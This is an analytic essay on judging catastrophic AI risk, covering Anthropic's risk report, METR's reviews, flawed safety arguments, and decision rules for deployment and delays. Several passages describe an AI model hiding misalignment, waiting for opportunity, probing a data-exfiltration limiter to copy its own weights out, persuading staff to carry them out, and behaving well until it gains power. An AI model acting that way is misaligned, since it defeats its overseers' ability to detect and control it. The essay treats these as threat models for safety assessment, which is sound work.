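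Anthropic also wrote in August that its evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so no single discovery forced the change. But its argument had weakened in some places. The newer models were more capable, which made it harder to argue that they couldn't hide their behaviour or carry out a complicated plan. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had also reduced Anthropic's confidence in Claim 3.2. And when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported while testing Mythos 5.

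This seems a reasonable way to use a rating, because a company that waited for proof of danger before moving away from "very low" would be treating its prior as a fact. But it means two careful people could read the same evidence and choose different ratings.

### What METR agreed with, and why

METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July was low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

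METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In Bayesian terms, this means the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose Anthropic would produce a report this reassuring 90% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. Someone who began with a 20% chance of high risk should lower it only to 14% after reading the report. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outside reader could easily give the report too much weight.

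Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR said the publication process changed none of its conclusions. A review of this kind can find weak reasoning, but it is much less likely to find an incident that Anthropic missed.

METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

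Those weeks provided two kinds of evidence. The lack of new demonstrations is useful because many people try hard to show what a new model can do, and they would probably have publicised any startling success. The lack of major incidents is weaker evidence about a model that might be waiting for a better opportunity. If a severely misaligned model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, a period without one would lower a 2% prior to 1.4%. If it had a 1% chance, the prior would hardly change. A developer also can't use either kind of evidence to justify the release, because it only becomes available afterwards.

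The January case among the four hacking-test incidents, which nobody knew about when METR made its remark, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It happened in a test and not in public use, so the remark was still accurate, but "no known incidents" was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

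Even an excellent safety case may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that matters, you have to add the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

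Suppose a study finds a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle collider will destroy the Earth. You think there is a 1% chance that the study contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to your estimate of the risk, which is 10,000 times the study's figure. If the physicists lowered their estimate to one in a trillion, yours would stay practically the same. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, which gives a risk of about one in a million.

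It isn't excessive to assume a 1% chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw. An analysis of medical journals suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Errors can also be in the model rather than the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

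In one analysis, physicists estimated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce dangerous "strange matter", which might convert the whole planet. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence. Thomas's view of the anthropic shadow implies that the mistake was in their correction. In either case, experts had published a mistaken argument about whether the planet was safe.

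The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Someone who discards a safety argument goes back roughly to what they believed before reading it, so this number is close to their prior. For colliders, most people's prior is very low, since no familiar process would let a laboratory machine destroy a planet. People disagree much more about AI. The table shows the total risk, in chances per million, when a safety case puts the risk at one in a million.

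| Chance that the safety case is flawed | Total risk, if the risk without it would be 0.1% | Total risk, if the risk without it would be 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 per million | 31 per million |
| 1% | 11 per million | 301 per million |
| 10% | 101 per million | 3,001 per million |

Reaching even modest confidence in an argument is hard. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the hacking safety case that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% sure of the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% sure of each component. With 90% confidence in each, the fragment would have a 48% chance of holding if the components were independent, and might have as little as a 30% chance if they weren't. A full safety case has many more components. They thought such high confidence in judgements about future events would be very hard to justify.

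They also tried getting the probabilities from language models instead of a panel of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but repeating it would not reveal an error that the models share.

A developer can raise confidence in a safety case by making a weaker claim. For example, "the chance of damage above a certain amount is at most 1%" may be easier to defend than "this model poses no cyber risk." The weaker claim still has to be strong enough to support the decision. If the safety case gives 95% confidence, the remaining 5% can account for most of the total risk when the possible harm is catastrophic.

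A possible flaw in the argument for a very low risk is mainly a reason to raise the estimate. A stated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. If the stated risk were 50%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take such studies at face value, the one in a billion in their example still becomes about one in 10 million.

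### Showing that a system can't do it

A developer can make a low prior easier to defend by showing that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm, even when people strongly disagree about the system's goals. Suppose one assessor gives a 0.1% chance that a model is misaligned, another gives 25%, and both accept that a misaligned model would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. Their upper limits on the risk are then one in 10 million and one in 40,000. If both limits are low enough for the decision, the disagreement about the model's goals doesn't matter. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the same estimates of misalignment give limits of 0.1% and 25%.

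To support an inability argument, a developer needs tests that the model fails, and must be sure the model isn't failing on purpose. New models keep passing the old tests. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development (R&D). The model had done so well on the relevant tests that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

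In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a limit from the tasks alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended task. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and on some information from Anthropic, which suggested an advance of about the expected size.

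The trend provided some of the evidence that a failed test would otherwise have provided, and relying on it assumes that abilities won't jump. By November the margin was smaller still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

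An inability argument therefore applies only to a particular model with particular tools, and it stops holding when the tests no longer show a limit. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted, and both arguments are much less developed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems would try to take control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. METR's October verdict is worrying because METR was most convinced by the part of the case that progress in AI will remove.

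### Parts simple enough to be perfect

Engineers sometimes have good reason to think that a simple component will never fail in a dangerous way. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, presents joint work with Bev Littlewood on such "possibly perfect" software. Perfect software can't fail, so its chance of failure on a given occasion is

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

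Careful design and proof can reduce the first factor, and testing can reduce the second. Suppose a nuclear safety system must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If engineers can justify a 90% chance that it is perfect, they only need tests showing that an imperfect version would fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

The idea becomes more powerful when a simple system backs up a complicated one. Engineers can then multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the backup is imperfect. This works because a perfect backup never fails, and they assume that an imperfect one fails every time the main system does. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the combined failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Engineers can't just multiply the two systems' failure rates, because a situation that defeats one may also be hard for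 the other.

An AI company might use this method for a device that limits how much data can leave a data centre, to stop a model from copying its own weights out. Such a device could be simple enough to check thoroughly. If the model would try to escape on one task in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the device has a flaw, the same multiplication gives an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 per task.

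That calculation assumes that the model would attempt an escape equally often whether or not the device had a flaw. A reactor's main safety system behaves the same even if its backup is broken, but a capable model might examine the device and attempt an escape only if it found a way through. The risk could then be as high as the full 1%, even if the model had behaved perfectly in every test with a sound device. The method still helps, because a perfect device would stop even a clever model. But the assurance then comes only from confidence in the device, not from the model's good behaviour in tests.

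Even if software is proven to meet its requirements, the requirements may be wrong. Rushby reports that every aircraft incident due to software came from flawed requirements rather than programming mistakes. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because some tanks were nearly out of fuel. Both of its fuel computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send any commands, and kept the backups off because the two computers had not both reported failure. Similarly, a limit on data leaving a building could work exactly as specified and still not stop a model from persuading an employee to carry the data out.

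### Several arguments with one assumption

A developer can also offer several arguments for the same conclusion, so that one still holds if another fails. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists gave three reasons not to worry. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and in that case cosmic ray collisions would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If it could lose its charge, it would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or would also destroy dense stars, which astronomers can see have survived.

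Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before. But if an acceptable risk was 1,000 expected deaths and the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The LHC has since run without incident, which is consistent with the physicists' conclusion but provides little evidence about a risk that would have been very small in any case.

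Anthropic's Claims 3.1 to 3.4 have a similar structure, but all four rely to some extent on the company being able to notice misalignment. Suppose each argument is three times as likely to succeed if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the arguments are independent, together they lower a 10% prior probability of misalignment to 0.14%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four methods. The posterior is then 1.2%, almost nine times as high. A fifth argument of the same kind would lower it only to 1.1%, and adding more would not take it below that.

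Adding an argument that doesn't depend on noticing misbehaviour would help much more than adding a fifth that does. One such argument is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, at least if it can't hide its abilities. Another could be based on a reliable method of reading a model's goals from its internal activity, if one existed. Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting reviewers into two teams, one to estimate the risk and one to try to show that the danger is real. This can expose a shared assumption if the second team can see evidence the first did not select.

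### Bounding harm across many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the prior into a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail contains many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability based on the prior and the data so far. Averaging their predictions of harm could be dangerous if the true theory has a low probability. The guardrail therefore uses the plausible theory that predicts the highest probability of harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

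The difficulty is deciding which theories are still plausible. In the version that allows conditions to change over time, the guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will stay on the list forever, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

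α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

If the true theory is on the list, the real risk is no higher than the highest risk predicted by any theory on the list. The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, and choosing α requires a lower limit on that probability. If the true theory's prior is 1 in 1,000 and the developer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005%. If nobody included the true theory, its prior is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

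They tested the idea in a simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, all equally likely at the start. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often caused an explosion. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories. Computing a list of theories for the real world would be far harder than for 1,024 rules.

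Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that data can't distinguish while a system's recording works properly. Under one theory, the records show whether harm really happened, and under the other, they show only whether someone recorded it. Both predict the same data, so the data don't change their relative odds from those set by the prior. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories under consideration and can block actions that might tamper with the records for the first time.

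The same approach could apply to the possibility that an AI model is deceptive. If a developer assigns a 1% prior to the theory that a model is behaving well only until it gains enough power, and that theory predicts every test result as well as its rivals do, its posterior stays at 1%. A guardrail with α at 0.005% would keep the theory on the list and block any action that would give the model that power. To permit such an action, the developer would have to find evidence that separates the theories or set α high enough to drop this one without evidence against it.

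## Deciding when reasonable priors still disagree

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what to do. Suppose deploying an AI model brings a gain of 1 unit if all goes well, a catastrophe costs 10,000 units, and keeping the model switched off costs nothing. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, the expected result of deploying is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10,000

This is positive only when p is below 1 in 10,001, so the *break-even risk* is about 1 in 10,000.

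| Two assessors' estimates of the risk | Expected result of deploying, in units | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 | +1.0 and +0.9 | Both deploy |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | +0.9 and −99 | They disagree |
| 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000 | +0.5 and −1.0 | They disagree |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 | −9 and −999 | Both refuse |

The assessors in the first row can act without resolving their disagreement, even though they differ by a factor of 10,000, while those in the third row differ only fourfold but reach opposite decisions.

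People also disagree about how much harm a catastrophe would do. If it did a million units of harm, the break-even risk would be about 1 in a million, and the assessor who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 would refuse to deploy too. A company and its critics should therefore check whether they disagree about the probability or about the harm.

The second row is the hard case. The assessor at 1 in 100,000 is the optimist, and the one at 1 in 100 is the pessimist. Both priors are reasonable and the evidence can't bring the two assessors to agree, but someone still has to decide.

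### Averaging the priors

If the decision-maker gives the two priors equal weight, the average risk is 0.5%, and deploying has an expected loss of 49 units. Under this average, deploying is worthwhile only if the pessimist's prior gets less than 0.9% of the weight. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives the optimist's prior more influence. With equal weights, the risk is then about 1 in 3,100, which is still too high to deploy, but deploying would be worthwhile if the pessimist's weight were below a third.

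Anyone who admits that the pessimist might be right can hardly avoid the arithmetic average, as the bird flu estimates showed, but it is difficult to know how to weight the views. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) criticises a calculation that averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of global warming as if all were equally credible. One study had found no upper limit, and including that result would have made the average infinite. He imagines estimating a quantity from one group of 10 measurements and another of 10,000. The upper limits are about 0.70 and 0.02, which average 0.36, but pooling the measurements gives 0.02, because the large group contains almost all the information. Nobody can count the measurements behind the optimist's and pessimist's views of AI, so the weights are another prior that the evidence can't correct.

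### Choosing the act with the best worst case

A decision-maker can avoid weighting the priors by calculating each act's expected result under every reasonable prior, then choosing the act whose worst expected result is best. The expected result of deploying could be as low as −99 units, while waiting is always 0, so a decision-maker using this rule would wait. They would still deploy in the first row of the table, where the worst expected result is +0.9. The rule is therefore less strict than judging each act by its worst possible outcome, which would forbid deployment at any risk above zero.

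*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives a formal argument for this kind of caution. A learner repeatedly chooses between abstaining, which always gives a reward of 0, and acting, which gives a reward of at most 1 but has no limit on losses. The usual advice to try uncertain options to learn about them is dangerous here, because one try can do irreparable damage. Plaut's method acts only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which roughly means in situations close to familiar ones. Plaut also proves that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no safe way of exploring will find the situations where acting is better than abstaining.

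The worst-case rule uses only the most alarming prior on the list, so the argument shifts to who may add to the list. If a critic persuades the decision-maker to admit an estimate of 10%, the decision must assume a risk of at least 10%, however many engineers are confident that the risk is lower.

The list can also be too short. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms that advanced AI could cause. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the details to reveal dangers that analysts had missed and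 to show that some frightening stories are implausible.

### Putting the burden of proof on the deployer

Under a precautionary rule, the model stays off until its developer shows the risk is acceptable. In the example, the developer has to lower the pessimist's estimate from 1% to below 0.01%, which takes evidence about 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If half of all dangerous flaws never show up in any test, no number of passed tests can lower that estimate below 0.5%, so the model stays off permanently.

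The best reason to make developers prove safety before deploying is that they control most of the evidence and collect most of the gain, while everyone shares the loss. This requirement gives them a strong reason to invent better tests, whereas they would have little reason to look for danger if they could deploy until someone else proved their system dangerous.

However, waiting can also be dangerous. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts rough numbers on a similar argument. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and 60% when a rival does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But the 20% risk from leading and the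 40% risk from stepping aside both fail any reasonable safety standard, so precaution rules out both options.

The worst-case rule can lead to the opposite choice when waiting is also risky. Suppose that keeping the model switched off leaves a 2% chance that a rival causes the same catastrophe, and that deploying the model would prevent this. Waiting then has an expected loss of 200 units, while the pessimist's estimate for deploying is 99, so the rule favors deploying.

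That conclusion depends on a claim about rivals that is as hard to check as the claim about the model. If three companies each believe that they are the safest, all three will race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race with illustrative numbers. Three competing companies go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. A developer that claims waiting is too dangerous should therefore bear the burden of proof for that claim too, including showing why it cannot reach an agreement with its rivals.

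### When the expected loss has no limit

All these rules used 10,000 units as the loss from a catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that the expected loss from some dangers may have no finite value.

A simple series shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe that causes a loss of 10,000 units has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so it adds 1 unit to the expected loss. Now consider worse catastrophes, each causing twice the loss of the one before. If each is also 60% less likely than the one before, they add 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total is 5 units. If each is only 40% less likely, they add 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

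Weitzman's *dismal theorem* gives a reason to expect the second pattern. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve. If analysts know how wide the curve is, extreme results have practically no chance. If they must estimate the width from data, their forecast is a mixture of many bell curves, and the few very wide ones make extreme results much more likely. More data reduce this effect, but no finite amount removes it. As consumption falls toward zero, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption has no limit.

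An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the loss. Weitzman does this by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor, which depends on how much a society values its own survival. If the society values survival at 100 times its yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. But the answer depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. The 10,000 units in the deployment example are a cap of this kind.

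Nordhaus rejects two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small its chance of hitting the Earth, but real societies accept small risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. The second is that the uncertain quantity has no upper limit. Weitzman had used a 1% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C, but Nordhaus derives an upper limit of about 12°C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data.

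He also notes that the theorem does not include policy choices. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would have no bearing on which policy to choose, however bad they were. For AI, if deploying and waiting both had unlimited expected losses, comparing the two totals would not show which to choose.

Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formalism. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from assumptions people can reasonably reject. But his second reply relies on a physical record, and AI has no comparable record. Extinction caps the number of people who could die, though anyone who counts future generations will set the cap enormously higher.

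Nordhaus suggests a check, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners calculate how far from the fault to build if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then repeat the calculation including rarer and rarer ones. If the distance levels off, they can ignore the even rarer earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends on where they stop. An AI developer could do the same with larger and larger losses, and should publish the largest loss it counts if the decision depends on that limit.

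### Expanding exposure in stages

A decision-maker can also divide one large decision into smaller ones. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works in aviation, where a type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests can't support confidence in the aircraft's whole working life, but they can help to support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months go well, they support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

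Researchers call this *confidence bootstrapping*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a version in which each stage depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through a limited future period without failure.

Suppose an assessor was 90% sure that an AI system would never fail, and the system has since completed 1,000 tasks without failing. The worst-case method of conservative Bayesian inference gives these limits for the next stage.

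| Tasks in the next stage | Worst-case chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9% |

A short stage is much safer than a long one, but dividing a million tasks into stages doesn't make a faulty system less likely to fail eventually. Stages help because people can stop after the first failure, so they don't help if that failure is irreversible.

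Each stage must also resemble the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies a self-driving car that moves to a new setting, where difficult situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. An assessor starts 80% confident in the car and 90% sure that the new setting is no harder. After 200 clean trials there, the assessor can be 84.4% confident if the car has no record in the old setting, and 89.9% if it also completed 1,000 clean trials in the old setting. Further trials in the old setting add almost nothing, because doubt about whether the new setting is harder limits the assessor's confidence. AI developers usually expand in the other direction, towards harder tasks and wider access, where it is more difficult to justify being confident that the new setting is no harder.

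### Agreeing beforehand what would change the decision

The optimist and pessimist can also agree on precursors and write down in advance how each result will affect the decision. Otherwise, either could explain away an unwelcome result. The optimist would refuse to deploy if the evidence favoured danger by slightly more than 10 to 1, while the pessimist would agree to deploy only if it favoured safety by about 100 to 1.

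Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree that a precursor has a 60% chance of appearing within a year if the model is dangerous and a 3% chance if it isn't. If it appears, the optimist's estimate rises to 1 in 5,000, and both refuse to deploy. If it doesn't, the pessimist's estimate falls only from 1% to 0.4%, which is still too high for the pessimist to accept deployment, so they continue to disagree.

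To justify one, they need a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly fail. A dangerous model here is one that would cause the catastrophe. The table shows how much each of them would pay for such a test before deciding, assuming that safe models always pass.

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Worth to the pessimist, in units | Worth to the optimist, in units |
|---|---|---|
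| 5% | 0 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 99.5% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The pessimist would refuse to deploy even after a pass on any of the first three tests, so those tests are worthless for this decision. The pessimist would deploy after a pass on the fourth test, and thinks a pass is 99% likely. The optimist would also give something up for the fourth test, because it removes nearly all of a small expected loss. Both should accept a delay that loses less than 0.10 units to get the fourth test, but neither should give up much to wait for the first.

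### What the delay of November 2026 buys

Anthropic's latest delay is a useful test of this reasoning. In November 2026 the company announced it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the main purposes were to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects including alignment.

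The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, although the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is short because other research continues while the training run waits. Waiting periods before a new AI model can help with AI research cause a longer delay, because they apply to one model after another.

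| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results from the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They explain that during the wait, researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

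Two or three extra days are worth very little in themselves, so the value of the six-week delay depends on what people do during it. A hundred people can do more than 11 person-years of work in six weeks. Better security can reduce the risk directly, even if it doesn't settle the argument between the optimist and the pessimist. Six weeks of work is much less likely to produce a test that catches over 99% of dangerous models. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders could learn more from that decision if they knew beforehand which results would satisfy the company.

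Delay also adds risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that the longer a deployed model stays in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Gan's model weighs this danger against what safety researchers learn during the delay. With its illustrative numbers, an extra month of safety research makes all later stages about 8% less dangerous. If researchers learned nothing, delay could only increase the danger.

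In such a model, someone who thinks every danger is 100 times smaller would divide both the danger of waiting and the danger avoided by 100. The optimist and pessimist could therefore agree that waiting makes AI safer, and disagree only about whether the improvement is worth what they give up by waiting. But they would have to agree on how fast safety researchers learn, which the models don't measure. Gan chose the rate of learning to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that stricter safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that waiting leads to learning.

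Critics of Anthropic's approach think the delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop. Slowing down would help if the driver could then see the edge in time to brake. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown. The two sides could test part of this disagreement by writing down now what a year of safety research should achieve if Amodei is right.
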